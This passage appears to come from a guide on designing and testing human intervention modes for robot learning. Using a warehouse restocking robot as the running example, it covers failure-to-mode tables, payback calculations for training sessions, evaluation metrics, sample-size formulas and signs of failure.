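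An owner may correct a robot arm less often because the arm has improved or because she is tired. Comparing her responses to the same fault over time helps to tell which. If she corrects nine out of ten tilted cups in the first hour but only half in the second, the system should treat her silence as weaker evidence that the arm did well, or suggest a break.

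## Selecting a set of intervention modes and testing it

Nobody can yet calculate which set of modes will work best for a given robot and its supervisors, so a designer has to choose a plausible set and test it. In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021) describe two ways a mode affects what an agent learns. It determines the form of the training data, and it affects how well people teach, which changes the amount and quality of those data. But they found no study that had traced a difference in people's workload to its effect on the agent's performance. Li and colleagues later trained policies and measured effort, but they trained the policies on one demonstrator's data and measured effort in other people.

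### From failures to modes

The choice can proceed in this order:

1. List the likely failures, how often each happens and what it costs.
2. Match each failure to the cheapest mode that supplies what the robot lacks.
3. Decide whether the person or the robot triggers that mode.
4. Tell users how each mode changes later behaviour.
5. Provide a way to stop the robot and a way to undo changes.
6. Pilot the set with the people who will use it.

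Cui and colleagues use the example of a warehouse robot that restocks shelves. The table pairs some failures such a robot might have with intervention modes.

| Failure | What the robot lacks | Cheapest suitable mode | Who triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It drops a new kind of bottle | A grip that works | A demonstration, or a recorded takeover | The robot, when an item is unfamiliar |
| It leaves boxes too near the edge | A better final position | A correction | The person |
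| It shelves detergent with food | A fact about the products | Guidance in words, saved as a rule | The person |
| It handles items more roughly than staff would like | A standard to aim for | A preference between two attempts | The robot, in quiet periods |
| It works worse after a training session | Its earlier policy | A fallback | The person, after a test |
| It moves towards someone's hand | Time to react safely | A stop | The person or a sensor |

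Which mode takes the least effort also depends on how much the robot has already learned. In Mehta and Losey's user study, people using two of the comparison methods could correct just a segment of the robot's movement, but after two demonstrations the robot was still so far from doing the task that they kept demonstrating all of it. Preferences have a similar limit. Cui and colleagues point out that if two grips are equally bad, a person can't show the robot how to hold the object by ranking them. A new robot therefore needs demonstrations before corrections or preferences become useful.

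A person can trigger an intervention mode if she is likely to be watching and can see the fault in time. Otherwise, the robot has to request intervention. Before relying on these requests, the designer can replay 50 recorded failures and count how many would have led the robot to make one. If 20 would not have, somebody still has to watch for failures like those or check the results.

### Explaining the controls

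The minigolf players, who didn't know how the algorithm used their input, could mark a stroke as bad even when it had brought the arm closer to the goal. The interface removed a negative mark if the player marked the same stroke as guidance, but it did little else to catch contradictions. Beierling and colleagues recommend brief explanations or cues that show people the consequences of their feedback. On the restocking robot, a button labeled "Use this grip as the model for all bottles" would tell the user more than one labeled "Guidance".

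People also need to know what the robot has learned. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), a robot's signals changed which examples people gave it and helped them keep track of what it had learned. But when the robot lacked a feature needed for one of the rules, people who saw the signals gave more examples than people who didn't, because they kept trying until they realised that the robot couldn't learn the rule. If a restocking robot can't sense weight, its users should know this before they try to teach it to put heavy boxes on the bottom shelf.

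Written instructions may not be enough. In *Teaching people how to teach robots*, Cakmak and Takayama (2014) left 30 people alone with a two-armed robot and a manual, and tested whether adding a written tutorial or a video helped. The video trained people best, but the researchers suspected that its effect was superficial and that trial and error still mattered. The tutorial could cause problems when the robot misheard spoken commands. A short video followed by practice on harmless tasks is therefore a sensible default.

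### Stopping, undoing and piloting

Controls for teaching a robot don't replace a way to stop it. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues more generally that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight.

Herrmann notes that people avoid using an emergency stop when restarting the system is slow or expensive, and let a faulty process run instead. For small faults, a pause that the user can end with one press is easier to use. Herrmann also recommends that the system show clearly when an intervention begins and ends, let people undo its effects, and record why they intervened. For the restocking robot, undoing a training session means restoring the earlier policy and setting aside the session's data, much as the minigolf robot did when someone loaded a fallback.

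If warehouse staff will supervise the robot, they should be the participants in the pilot. All the participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues worked for a large technology company and had some familiarity with agents, so other users might check an agent's work differently. It helps to ask each person what a control will do before they press it. Five or six people can reveal a confusing button, but they are too few to show which of two good sets of intervention modes is better.

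Interventions are hard to study in a laboratory because, as Herrmann says, they respond to exceptional problems that researchers can't easily anticipate or reproduce. Designers can partly get around this by planting failures, such as programming the robot to misplace a box, so that they know how many there were to catch.

### What a training session is worth

Suppose the robot does 500 tasks a day and fails 10% of them unless someone takes over. If each takeover lasts 60 seconds, the 50 takeovers cost 50 minutes a day. A 75-minute demonstration session that cuts the failure rate to 6% would reduce this to 30 minutes. The session saves 20 minutes a day, so it pays for itself in 75 / 20 = 3.75 days. In general,

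days to pay back = session time / (tasks per day × drop in failure rate × time per takeover).

The answer depends on how much the robot learns. If the session cuts the failure rate only to 9%, it saves 5 minutes a day and needs 15 days to make up the time it took, which is too long if the products change every two weeks.

The calculation also leaves out the time spent watching. If someone has to watch the robot for a whole eight-hour shift to catch its failures, supervision takes eight hours both before and after the training session, so 20 minutes less steering frees no staff time. Staff can use the rest of the shift for other work only if the robot reliably asks for help.

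Training is more worthwhile when failures take longer to clean up. Suppose the supervisor catches 90% of failures, and each one she misses takes 30 minutes to clean up. Before the session, 45 takeovers and 5 missed failures take 45 + 150 = 195 minutes a day. Afterwards, 27 takeovers and 3 missed failures take 27 + 90 = 117 minutes. The session now saves 78 minutes a day and makes up for the time it took within a day.

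Time saved is the wrong basis for choosing intervention modes when a failure is irreversible. Suppose ten of the 500 daily tasks involve glass bottles of solvent, and a takeover comes too late once a bottle slips. At a 10% failure rate, the robot breaks one bottle a day. If training lowers the rate to 6%, it still breaks three in a five-day week. Having a person approve the grip before each lift, at 20 seconds per check, would take less than four minutes a day. If she spots nine out of ten bad grips, breakages fall to one every ten days without training the robot, and to about one every 17 days with training. She could become much less effective if approving grips becomes a habit, so the designer should test her with planted bad grips. If one broken bottle every 17 days is still too many, a person should move the bottles.

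Minutes are only a rough measure of effort. Cui and colleagues say they don't capture the full burden of teaching, and call for measures that work across modes. They cite one proposal that also counts how complex a question is and how much it resembles earlier ones. Until such measures exist, a designer can budget in minutes and use a workload questionnaire to check that the quicker option isn't more exhausting.

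### Measuring success

The main test is how well the robot performs without help after training, because success during training may owe more to the supervisor than to the robot. *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* avoided this problem by running each participant's policy 50 times in simulation after every training episode. Twenty inexperienced people taught a kitchen task in two modes. The median number of episodes needed to reach 80% of the maximum reward was 5 in the first mode and 5.5 in the second, compared with 111 for a robot learning alone. These medians exclude the participants who never reached that level, one in the first mode and two in the second, so they slightly overstate how reliable teaching was.

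Cui and colleagues distinguish between performance on the training data, new cases of the same kind, and cases that differ substantially from the training data. For the restocking robot, this means testing with the bottles from the demonstrations, other bottles of the same types, and products it has never seen. A robot that succeeds only with the original bottles has probably memorised them.

Confirming a small improvement takes a large test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 6%, the designer needs about 720 unaided tasks before training and 720 after it. At 500 tasks a day, each set takes about a day and a half.

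The designer should also record how many minutes people spend per successful task, including time for watching, answering requests, demonstrating and tidying up. Workload and usability questionnaires measure different things, and Cui and colleagues cite evidence that using both may predict performance better than using either alone.

To estimate how many failures people miss, someone has to inspect a random sample of the tasks that nobody interrupted. Even if a sample of 60 contains no failures, the failure rate among all uninterrupted tasks could still be about 5%.

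The designer should compare reliance with reliability separately for each kind of task, as with the mugs and wine glasses. The two can match even when the supervisor intervenes on the wrong attempts. If the robot can shelve 70% of bottles unaided and the supervisor leaves it alone on 70% of them, she may still be interrupting good attempts and ignoring bad ones. The designer should therefore also measure the share of failures the supervisor prevents and the share of good attempts she interrupts.

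### Why a falling intervention rate can mislead

A drop in interventions is welcome if the robot has improved, but interventions also drop when the supervisor stops watching. The table gives an invented example of each, with the intervention rate falling from 30% to 10% in both. It assumes that an intervention always rescues a failing task.

| Per 100 tasks | First month | Later, if she has stopped watching | Later, if the robot has improved |
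|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would fail without help | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Interventions | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Failures prevented | 28 | 10 | 9 |
| Needless interventions | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tasks that succeed in the end | 98 | 80 | 99 |

A manager who sees only the intervention rate might reduce supervision further in either case. If the supervisor has stopped watching, the success rate has already fallen from 98% to 80%. Training could make this worse if the system treats silence as approval, because the 20 failed tasks among the 90 uninterrupted ones would enter the training data as good examples.

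Two checks can help distinguish a robot that has improved from a supervisor who is missing its failures. In a test without human help, the robot would succeed 70% of the time if it hasn't changed and 90% if it has improved. Planting failures would show whether the supervisor still notices them. Without either check, a falling intervention rate shouldn't count as evidence that the robot has learned.

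### Designing a comparison

To find out what a mode contributes, researchers need to compare sets that differ only in that mode. The minigolf study added six modes at once, so the speed slider alone might explain much of the gain. A designer who already has a full set can test it with and without one mode, which also shows whether that mode is worth keeping when the others are available.

Two modes may also help more together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose people get 5 hits with preferences alone, 20 with preferences and a speed slider, 8 with preferences and guidance, and 26 with all three. The slider adds 15 hits and guidance adds 3, so together they should add 18 if their effects are independent. They add 21, so combining them adds 3 more hits, which an experiment can measure only if it includes all four groups.

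Each group also has to be large enough. For two groups of equal size, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the number of people needed per group as approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 / d²,

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For d = 1, n is about 16, and an exact calculation gives slightly more. With 15 people per group, a study can therefore reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation. Halving d quadruples the requirement, to 64 per group.

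In the minigolf study, the standard deviation was about 13 hits out of 80, averaged over the two groups. The whole set of extra modes raised the mean by 17 hits, which was large enough to detect. But if a single mode added 5 hits, a study with 15 people per group would fail to detect the effect more than 80% of the time. Detecting it reliably would take over 100 people per group.

Many studies are too small for such questions. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a median of 20 participants in user studies at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Its researchers calculated beforehand that they needed about 37 people in one group and 30 in the other to detect a weak preference, and they recruited 50 for each. It is therefore informative that they found no strong preference.

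The number of participants needed also depends on what the researchers measure. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) reports a calculated chance of only 41% that an experiment with 25 participants would clearly support its hypothesis. For one measure, how efficient the interaction seemed under difficult conditions, the chance was 90% in the follow-up experiment. Designers should choose the main measure and calculate the sample size before recruiting participants.

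A study needs fewer participants if each person tries both sets. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation, about 34 people are enough if their two scores are moderately correlated (0.5), compared with 128 split between two separate groups. But people who have taught a robot once will teach it differently the next time, so half should start with one set and half with the other. The robot must also return to the same initial policy before each person switches sets.

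If a large study isn't possible, researchers can report the size of an effect and its uncertainty. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did this for their new interface for checking an agent's work. People who correctly identified wrong answers did so 0.65 standard deviations faster with the interface, but the 95% interval ran from 1.54 faster to 0.12 slower, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or none. Among people who accepted wrong answers, confidence rose by 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88.

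Researchers should log what people do as well as ask what they like, because the minigolf players praised guidance that had no measurable effect on their hits. A useful log includes the time, the mode, who triggered it, what the robot was doing and what happened next, as well as any abandoned attempts. If people open the demonstration screen and then leave, they may need an easier procedure. They may not know what the screen is for if they never open it.

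A single session can't show which habits people will form. A practical rule is to continue the trial until the use of each mode has stayed roughly steady for two weeks, then repeat the unaided test and the planted failures. Simulated people can help eliminate weak algorithms before this stage, but they can't show which controls staff will ignore.

### Signs of failure and remedies

The remedies below are starting points, because the same sign can have more than one cause.

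| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions fall but inspections still find failures | The supervisor has stopped watching | Shorten her watch, plant failures and have the robot request help |
| She makes the same correction every day | The system doesn't store it, or the robot can't represent it | Check that corrections reach the training data, then add the missing feature or a fixed rule |
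| The robot does well with help and badly alone | She rescues it before the hard part | Collect demonstrations of that part and test the robot alone more often |
| It handles familiar items but fails on new ones | The examples are too alike | Vary the items, positions and teachers |
| People rarely use a mode | It takes too much effort, or they can't see its effect | Simplify it and let people practise, then remove it if use stays low and it isn't needed for safety |
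| People like a mode that makes no measurable difference | Its effect is delayed, too small to detect or absent | Compare the set with and without it |
| People approve planted failures | They approve by habit | Keep approval for irreversible actions and make overrides more deliberate |
| People stop the robot over small faults | They have no quick way to correct it | Add a pause that lets them adjust the movement |
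| Performance drops after training | The new data contain mistakes or contradictions | Restore the saved policy and inspect the data before using them again |
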